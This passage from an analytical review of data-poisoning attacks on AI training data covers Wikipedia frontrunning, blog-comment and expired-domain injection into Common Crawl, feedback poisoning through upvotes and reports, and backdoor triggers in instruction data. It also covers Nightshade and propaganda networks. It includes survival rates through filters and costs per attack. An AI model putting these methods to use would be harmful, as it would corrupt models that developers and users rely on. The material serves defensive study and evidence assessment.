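To find out how long malicious edits to Wikipedia last, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" searched 18 months of edits, up to June 2022, for those whose comments showed that an editor was undoing an earlier change. About 32% of the undone changes had stood for more than an hour.

That would suggest a success rate of nearly a third, but their published estimate is far lower because they assumed bad luck at both ends. Let $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ be the earliest and latest times at which the programs could have copied article *i*, and let the attacker edit at the predicted time plus some adjustment *a*. The estimated success rate over the set of articles *D* is

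$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\right]\left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\right)$$

where $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that someone undoes the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. An edit thus counts only if the attacker makes it before the earliest possible copying time and it survives until the latest. Editing earlier makes it more likely to be in time but also gives editors longer to undo it. The best adjustment gives 0.065.

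A single well-timed edit has, on average, a 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot, so an attacker who edited 1,000 typical articles would succeed with about 65. Carlini and colleagues describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that would require editing every article within about a day, and Wikipedia would block the attacker long before they finished, as the researchers acknowledge. For a small number of articles, 6.5% may be too low, because the researchers allowed only one attempt per article and an attacker could repeat the edit after each reversal. Their data also include only changes that somebody noticed and undid, and a false claim subtle enough to go unnoticed would not need to be timed.

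The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The attack was easier in 22 of them than in English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, and they change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones.

The researchers calculated all of these rates instead of testing them with malicious edits, which they thought would be unethical. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but the study lists no change to how Wikimedia takes snapshots.

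The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot depends on the model. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied text dataset. In Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open language model Olmo 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, about 0.004% of all documents in the dataset would be poisoned. The near-constant number of 250 documents reported in 2025 suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. If the share determined the effect, a rate this low would rule out a large one.

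### Reaching the rest of the web

Developers often get web text for pretraining from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. An attacker can buy an expired domain that its crawler has visited before, put poisoned content there, and wait for the crawler to return. No editor will remove the content, so it can enter every snapshot for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. Links on the page can also lead the crawler to more of the attacker's pages. Carlini and colleagues spent only 84 cents scanning ten years of Common Crawl's records for suitable domains.

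Buying the domain doesn't guarantee that a crawler will visit it regularly. One of the domains the researchers bought received more than 90% of the recorded crawler visits, while others received few over three years. The researchers had set their domains to return errors, which may have reduced the number of visits, so an attacker who served real pages might get more.

Common Crawl is so big that an attacker could poison only a small proportion of it, but most developers train on a selection from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of poison would make up 0.00000025% of a full snapshot. If it got into CC-100, a multilingual dataset selected from Common Crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Filtering can therefore increase the poisoning rate if the poison gets through the filter. Neither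 of the 2023 attacks tested whether poison would get through.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues did follow the poison through the filters. Their attacker doesn't own any websites but uses software to post comments on other people's blogs and news pages. The method, which they call HalfLife, splits the probability of inclusion into three factors:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

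The first factor is the share of pages on which an attacker could place a comment. The second is the chance that the comment is still there after the developer converts the page to plain text, which removes menus and other clutter. The third is the chance that the text then passes the filters. Each probability applies only to what has survived the earlier steps.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot made in late 2025 and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored pages with short questions and answers, about 37 words long on average, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software used for Dolma 3. The comments survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those got through all the filters. The whole calculation for 10,000 pages looks like this:

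| Stage | Share that remains | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 10,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page counts as English | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 13 |

The product of the three factors is 0.13%, or 13 pages in 10,000, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. A further step that removed duplicate documents made no difference.

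The 0.13% figure is for a page picked at random from the crawl. Most such pages have nowhere to post a comment, so an attacker would skip them. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, which is much more worrying than 0.13% for anyone trying to keep poison out.

Other factors make the attack look harder. The 3.4% includes comment sections that require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found forms that accept posts without an account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%. If the attacker could use only those, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites have spam protection that doesn't show in the stored page, or moderators who approve each comment before it appears. The crawler also has to return to the page after the attacker posts there. Of the 3.15 billion pages in one Common Crawl snapshot from 2022, 1.3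 billion had not been in any earlier one, so the selection changes a good deal over time.

Graf and colleagues exaggerate the danger when they point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. To poison 0.13% of a Common Crawl snapshot, an attacker would have to post on all of its roughly 107 million pages with comment sections. They also compare a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished dataset. The estimate is more useful for judging attacks that need only a few hundred documents, which take far fewer comments.

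For this study, the researchers tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and posted nothing on real websites. With default settings that allow anonymous comments, automated posts went up without an account and remained in the extracted text.

#### Why advertisements don't work

Buying advertisements on other people's pages probably won't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty.

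Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them showed the advertisement in a frame from another website, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, none of it from an advertiser. The result applies to advertisements that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are part of the page's own text and might well survive, but the attacker would have to arrange each one with the site's owner.

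### Whether heavy filtering keeps poison out

AI laboratories filter web data heavily, which probably keeps much of this poison out of commercial models. In HalfLife, the filters removed about 95% of the pages they received, but mainly because they remove most web pages. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned versions, a difference they don't consider significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article barely changes the score. They also don't check whether anything is true, and a test comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every filter.

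Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the comments over several rounds, using each round's results to improve the next, but survival hardly changed. This would make sense if a comment's survival depends mainly on the page it is posted on, in which case choosing a better page should help more than better wording. An attacker who ran the public filters on pages beforehand and posted only on those that passed might raise each comment's chance of survival from 4% to near 72%, the share that survive text extraction. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the developer uses filters similar to the public ones.

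Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, which weakens many backdoors but leaves most trigger-free poison in place. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gibberish meant to teach a model to break down survived in only 1.2% of poisoned documents and a rare-string trigger survived in 6.7%. False claims in ordinary language survived in 65%.

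In split-view poisoning, the timing of the filter matters more than its strictness, because the publisher filters the images before releasing the list and the attacker replaces them afterwards. A developer who filters again after downloading might catch some of the replacements, for example by checking whether each image fits its caption. When frontrunning targets Wikipedia, the poisoned article is likely to pass quality filters easily, because developers often train these filters to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia.

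The main uncertainty is how private pipelines compare with the one open pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. The large laboratories may run their own crawlers, visit different sites and use much stricter filters. If a laboratory kept only a tenth as many of these pages, a comment's chance of inclusion would fall from 4% to 0.4%, and the attacker would need ten times as many comments to get the same number of poisoned documents. If it removed all comments before training, the chance would be close to zero. A laboratory could estimate its own exposure by searching its training set for comment sections, but outsiders have no way to check.

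## Poisoning through uploads, reports and ratings from users

An attacker who clicks "not spam" in a webmail account can be much more confident of reaching the training set than one who posts a comment on a blog, because the webmail operator collects such reports to learn from them. A crawler may never visit the blog, and the comment may be filtered out if it does. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an attacker usually can't change an existing database of malware used for training, but can often submit new samples to the repositories that feed it.

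### What an account gives the attacker

The attacker here has one or more ordinary accounts with a service that trains models on what its users submit. They can upload files, report messages or rate answers. They can't see the training set, and some services let them label examples but not write them. The operator may also discard some of what they send.

If the operator retrains often, the attacker can use the feedback to keep the amount of poison small. Suppose an attacker wants the toy malware filter to pass a file that scores 5.5. After *n* uploads that score 14 and carry the label "benign", the threshold is

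$$T(n) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200 + 14n}{100 + n} + 8\right)$$

which exceeds 5.5 once *n* reaches 10. An attacker working blind might upload twenty files to be safe. One who can test the filter after each retraining could upload five, see that it still blocks the file, upload five more and stop, leaving half as much poison for anyone to find.

Repeated attempts help even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

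The disadvantage for attackers is that accounts leave records. An operator can see that a thousand reports came from a handful of addresses and delete them together. Attackers respond by spreading the work over more accounts. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience, describes busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses, which grew largely because so many services limit what each account or address can do.

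### "Not spam" reports against Gmail's filter

According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting massive numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. If the filter learned from these wrong labels, it would shift its boundary between spam and legitimate email and let similar emails through.

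Bursztein describes the campaigns as attempts and doesn't report whether they got more spam into people's inboxes, or for how long. He classes them as data poisoning and warns designers not to rely too heavily on mistakes that users report, which suggests that such reports entered the training data. But Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so a campaign that shifted one classifier might still not have got more spam through. False reports might also have improved a sender's reputation without changing any classifier's weights.

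In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested attacks on SpamBayes, a much simpler filter. They showed that an attacker who controls only 1% of the training messages can make the filter useless. The attacker could also make it block particular emails that a victim was supposed to receive. But for a filter that learns from 100 million messages, 1% would be a million, well beyond what one person could report by hand.

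In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein discusses this under data poisoning, but such ratings can lower an app's average score directly, without any model learning from them.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a poisoning incident at VirusTotal in 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compile time and code that was 74–98% similar. An unknown person had used a tool that automatically rewrites program code to make variants of one ransomware file, some of which no longer ran.

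The original text of the entry, in *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), also says that several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most of the files wouldn't run. It concludes that the variants poisoned the dataset behind the vendors' models.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The variants came from real ransomware and still resembled it, so an existing detector could have recognised them without retraining, or a vendor could have put their fingerprints on a blocklist. The entry doesn't identify a retrained model or a harmless file that a detector then blocked by mistake, and it doesn't include how long any effect lasted. The incident is good evidence that one person could get a burst of altered files into a widely shared malware collection, but it reveals little about what those files did to anyone's model.

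### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case, but it may not have been data poisoning in the narrow sense. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after it had posted many offensive messages. According to MITRE ATLAS, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group of 4chan users exploited this until Tay repeated abusive language to people who hadn't prompted it.

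Much of Tay's worst output may have been repeated from users, since its "repeat after me" command made it post whatever they dictated. According to a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), 4chan users began provoking Tay at 11:00, with little success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first wrote that the dictated phrases became part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence that Tay had reused them. If Tay only repeated the phrases on command, this was a run-time attack rather than data poisoning.

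Other offensive tweets may have come from data that Microsoft collected before the launch. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argued that many of the tweets that attracted attention were almost exact copies of older ones, and thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing from its conversations. According to the computer scientist Kristian Hammond in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Tay recorded users' text, cut it up and reassembled it, which he was reluctant to call learning. If so, Tay worked more like a retrieval database, and deleting the stored text might have repaired it.

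These are outsiders' reconstructions. The blogger admitted having no access to Tay's code, and Smerity had to guess what kind of model it was. The best evidence of learning would be an offensive phrase that users introduced on launch day and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. MITRE ATLAS says this happened but gives no example, so it is uncertain whether Tay's weights were ever retrained on the abuse.

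Whatever the mechanism, the effect lasted less than a day because Microsoft switched Tay off. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online on 30 March while testing it, and it posted tweets about drugs. Those tweets don't show whether the system had kept anything from the first day.

A lesser-known chatbot better illustrates what people usually believe happened to Tay. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The logs pointed to one abusive user. The developer left the bot running, and it improved as it learned from other people, but it still made occasional racist remarks months later. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it fits the pattern of a model that keeps learning without discarding its old data.

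### How ratings change a language model

Developers of language models also collect judgements from people, both paid annotators and ordinary users. In the classic version of training on human feedback, a person sees two answers to a prompt *x* and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

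over all the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. A poisoned rating therefore affects the final model indirectly, by changing what the reward model rewards.

Suppose 90 honest raters prefer answer A to answer B and 10 attackers prefer B. If the reward model were trained on this prompt alone, the best-fitting difference in score would be log(90/10), or about 2.2 in favour of A. The attackers have narrowed the gap, but they would need a majority to reverse it.

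If the prompt contains a trigger, or concerns a subject that nobody else asks about, the ten attackers supply all of its ratings and no longer have to outnumber all the honest raters. Honest ratings of similar prompts still offer some protection, because a real reward model also generalises from those.

Rando and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to safety training in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker adds a secret word to prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one, so that the word later works like a jailbreak. For the attack to succeed, the reward model must learn to make an exception when the word is present, and the language model must then learn the same exception from its rewards. If none of the prompts used for reinforcement learning contain the word, the language model may never learn the exception.

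Some newer methods train the language model on ratings without a separate reward model, so poisoned ratings affect the language model directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons between answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Upvotes from ordinary users

Earlier work on feedback attacks usually assumed that the attacker controls both the prompt and the answers. A chatbot user writes only the prompt, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that such a user can carry out. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when the model chooses the false one. In the stronger version, the prompt ends with the question that the attacker wants the model to answer wrongly for other users.

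The random choice is there because an upvote teaches a model little if it was going to give that answer anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the model picks the false statement, with *p* = σ(*z*), where *z* is a number that training adjusts. The upvote pushes log *p* upwards, and its slope is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

The attacker also can upvote a false answer only when the model gives one, which happens in a share *p* of attempts, so the average push per prompt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about 25 times as large as at *p* = 0.01. When Hillel and colleagues asked models to choose in this way, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two open models with about seven billion parameters gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

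They then trained one of the open models, Zephyr-7B, with KTO on 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of which were poisoned. They tested it by asking it to choose between a true and a false answer, and by letting it answer freely.

| What the poison taught | False or insecure option chosen | Effect on free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 65% | None |
| A false financial headline is true | 81% | None |
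| Code that skips a security check | 53% | Insecure code in 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal 5% of the time and the false headline 34% of the time. The increases are large, but each question had only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The simpler version of the attack, without the added question, raised the rate for the invented animal to 51%, so that model chose the false answer about as often as the true one.

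The false claims mostly failed to appear in the model's free-form answers, which are closer to what users would see. They had no effect there even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model repeated the claim in 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If so, poisoning is probably a greater risk for coding assistants than for factual answers.

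The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Pretraining attacks also needed a near-constant number of poisoned examples, and one person could plausibly produce a few hundred ratings. But 1% is a large share for a chatbot with millions of users. A hundred ratings in ten million would be 0.001%, far below the shares the experiment tested.

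The training method may matter too. The results look much weaker under DPO than under KTO, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. They also inserted the poison directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether a company's filters would remove it. A filter could probably learn to recognise a prompt that spells out two statements and asks the model to pick one at random, because such prompts are fairly distinctive.

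#### How much of this reaches a commercial chatbot

Hillel and colleagues state that providers periodically update their models with user feedback, citing OpenAI's April 2025 account of why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. How exposed a chatbot is to poisoning depends on which conversations its developer trains on. Terms of service can show whose conversations a company is allowed to use, but this gives only an upper limit on the exposure, because the company may use a small sample of them, or use the text and ignore the ratings.

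Sampling alone can greatly increase the number of ratings an attacker must submit. If the attack needs *k* poisoned ratings in the training set and the company trains on a share *s* of all rated conversations, the attacker must submit about *k*/*s*. For *k* = 200 and *s* = 1%, that is 20,000 ratings, more than an ordinary user could submit unnoticed in an afternoon. If the company also trains on the text of conversations, the attacker gains another route, because users write half of that text.

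### Instruction data and public repositories

A contributor to an instruction dataset writes both the request and the answer, and so avoids the main obstacle facing an attacker who can only upvote. Hillel and colleagues measured the effect of supplying the answers, though with feedback data instead of instructions. When they put their chosen answers directly into the training set, at the same 10% poisoning rate, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions, whereas upvotes alone had not changed its answers to such questions.

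*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) reviews earlier work in which poisoning a small share of instruction data was enough to plant a backdoor. One attack taught a model to respond negatively to queries that began with the word "OpenAI". Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, which would be 50 examples in a set of 50,000, raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. Because the trigger is an ordinary word, users would supply it themselves.

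Their own tests covered five backdoor designs and four models that had one to eight billion parameters and had already gone through safety training. With no defence, prompts containing the trigger produced the forbidden behaviour 75% of the time on average. As in most of this research, the poison was in the fine-tuning set from the start.

Anyone with an account can upload a poisoned dataset to Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models and data, but the upload affects a model only if a developer chooses to train on it. The attacker therefore has to make the dataset look useful or add examples to a collection that developers already trust. Arcee used public instruction data for Trinity Large, which shows that this route exists but not that anyone has exploited it.

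Hugging Face now displays security scans, including results from VirusTotal (2025), next to model files and datasets. This should help against files that contain malicious code. A virus scanner would probably still pass an instruction dataset full of well-written but wrong answers, because it contains no malicious code.

### Private fine-tuned copies

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their own copy of a model on examples they upload. The training changes only that copy. Deliberately uploading harmful examples, for instance to weaken the model's safety training, is better described as misuse than as poisoning, because the customer controls the training data and gets the model they wanted.

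Customer fine-tuning becomes data poisoning when an outsider plants examples in the customer's data, perhaps through support tickets or product reviews that the customer later uses for training. The victims are then the people who use that customer's product. The damage could spread further if the customer publishes its fine-tuned copy of the model, or if the AI company also trains a shared model on the customer's data.

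A high success rate in a fine-tuning experiment is therefore direct evidence only about the copy the researchers trained. To affect every user of a commercial model, the same poison would have to enter the company's own training set, where it would probably make up a far smaller share of the data.

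## Deliberate poisoning of the open web so far

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Outside the laboratory, artists and protesters have published material meant to spoil AI models, and many researchers suspect propagandists of doing the same. Judging their success means keeping four findings apart:

1. Someone published the content.
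2. A crawler captured it.
3. It is in a released training dataset.
4. A deployed model behaves differently because of it.

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the next.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Participating website owners set up their servers to pass AI crawlers' requests to the service, so the crawlers collect faulty material. Futurism, which covered the launch, describes the aim as sabotaging AI models and repeats an anonymous source's claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

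A crawler trap is meant mainly to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages, but those pages can also end up in training data.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tracked the output of Poison Fountain and two traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 by hand. Of the 164 code samples, 66.5% had at least one defect, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist or logic that does the opposite of what it should. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the public filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed, and nearly all of Poison Fountain's code was. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2%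 were defective.

These numbers don't show that Poison Fountain's code is reaching coding models. StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves web pages, so someone would first have to upload the code to a repository. The audit also covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much worse this code is than ordinary code, which also has bugs.

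For text, the researchers reproduced the filters of three public datasets. The table gives the share of documents that passed.

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

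Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three sets of filters more often than a random crawled page did, mainly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. When the filters removed the text, they did so because of its format. Most of it resembles technical documentation, and a rule that most words must contain a letter removes real documentation even more often than it removes Poison Fountain's text.

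Format also affected how many pages from a blogger's trap passed FineWeb's filters. About 69% of its archived pages passed. In a rebuilt version, 91.9% passed, but only 16.4% did after the researchers removed the full stop at the end of each paragraph.

Reddit users disclosed eight web addresses that supposedly served such material, and Common Crawl captured generated output from three of them. Its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 held 564 distinct documents from those three: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses, and the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no Common Crawl record. The total excludes 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had mentioned those sites.

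Zhang and colleagues found only one page in a released dataset, a Nepenthes page in FineWeb. They searched the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls, which together had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze. About 3% of archived maze pages pass FineWeb's filters, so they should have found about one. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

They didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 in the 2025 pretraining study, and those 250 all taught the same behaviour. Poison Fountain's errors vary between responses, so they may partly cancel out, like the careless labels in the toy malware filter.

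### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program that artists can run on their pictures before posting them. It changes each picture slightly, so that an image generator trained on enough of the altered pictures learns to draw the wrong thing. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report in *Nightshade* that the program had 250,000 downloads in its first five days.

The attack exploits how rarely any one subject appears in training data. Only 0.049% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, mention dragons. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about dragons therefore has to compete only with the dragon pictures, not the whole dataset.

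Suppose the aim is to make a generator draw cats when users ask for dogs. Pairing cat pictures with captions about dogs would work, but a filter that compares images with captions would catch most of them. Nightshade instead starts with a real dog picture *x* that has an accurate caption. It also takes a typical cat picture *x*ᵃ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(x^a)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

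where *E* is the encoder that turns pixels into the features a generator learns from, and δ and ε are the change and its limit, as for adversarial examples. To a person the result still looks like a dog, but its features resemble those of a cat, and the generator learns to associate them with the word "dog".

About 100 such pictures were enough to corrupt a subject in each of four image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, whereas plain mislabelled pictures took 500 to 1,000. The damage spread to related subjects, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at drawing everything.

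The training runs were much smaller than a commercial developer's. Three of the generators were existing models that the researchers updated with 100,000 images, and they trained the fourth from scratch on a million. For the fourth, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of related subjects. LAION-Aesthetic has roughly 624,000 pictures related to dragons. If the same ratio held, poisoning "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on that dataset would take about 12,500 pictures, which is too many for most individual artists but not for a large group that agreed on a target.

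The developer can also try to remove the changes before training. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a tool from the same year that trains a neural network to reconstruct the added pattern and then subtracts it from the picture. It works on changes like Nightshade's because they have a regular structure.

Other evidence comes from Glaze, an earlier program by the same team, meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator to copy an artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that adding noise to a picture and then enlarging the picture with an image model almost completely defeated Glaze, even after an update. Glaze's developers have disputed some of the attacks on it. Their paper *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues,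 2023) found that one method of removing Glaze's protection had little effect for artists who weren't already famous historical figures. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the developers also pointed out that the noise method lowers image quality, and they released a version of Glaze that they said resists it better.

Developers have the advantage of moving last. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that the person protecting a picture has no control over it after release, while the other side can choose any cleaning method. An artist can't update copies that a crawler has already saved. But cleaning billions of images costs money, and developers may not bother unless they think poison is common.

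### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers blocked the network's sites from their training data. The sites were so awkward for human readers that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded they were probably meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", as it recounts in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*. The motive is plausible but inferred from how the sites look and how much they publish.

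There is good evidence that crawlers captured the articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab (DFRLab), counted about 40,000 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

The evidence for released datasets is much weaker. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reported finding nearly 29,000 of the network's documents in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from NVIDIA. But his counts of the same domains in Common Crawl begin in 2013, about a decade before the English site launched, and most of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so he probably counted their articles too. He estimated that only 2.68% of the documents he found were hardcore propaganda.

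#### Training or live retrieval

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Live retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so blocking the network's sites would fix the problem. Many people nevertheless took the report as proof of poisoned training data. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots.

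Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries and in several sessions, for 416 answers in all. 5% of the answers supported a false claim. About 8% cited a site in the network, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched stories the network's sites had carried and mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were running into "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material.

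They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Their own sample was small, and five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard.

A data void can also aid deliberate manipulation, because propagandists can fill it with false claims. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to accidental gaps in coverage and others to deliberate manipulation. In either case, the false claim can reach the user through a live search.

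The timing also suggests retrieval rather than training. In November 2024, a few months before NewsGuard's audit, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English site. Companies may have collected more with their own crawlers, and a model could have learned the same claims from the Russian state media that the network copies. Still, training on the network's English pages probably does not explain most of what NewsGuard found.

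A larger study of AI search assistants supports the same conclusion. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, a much broader category than the Pravda network, in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

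Retrieval can explain the answers tested so far, but later models may have trained on the pages Common Crawl has captured since. Auditors could check by turning off web search and putting the same questions to models trained before and after those pages were captured.

### Whether a deployed model has changed

There appears to be no public evidence that an outsider's poison has changed the behaviour of a deployed frontier model. The closest case comes from DFRLab, which prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

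This is strong evidence that the model had trained on the text. It doesn't show that RT wrote the article to influence AI models, or that a chatbot built on this model would tell users the claims are true. DFRLab couldn't run the same test on the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. DFRLab also tested text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and the model reproduced none of it.

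The lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance. AI companies rarely publish their training data, a backdoor can easily go unnoticed, and a slight drop in code quality would be hard to trace to one source.

### Protest, self-defence and harm to others

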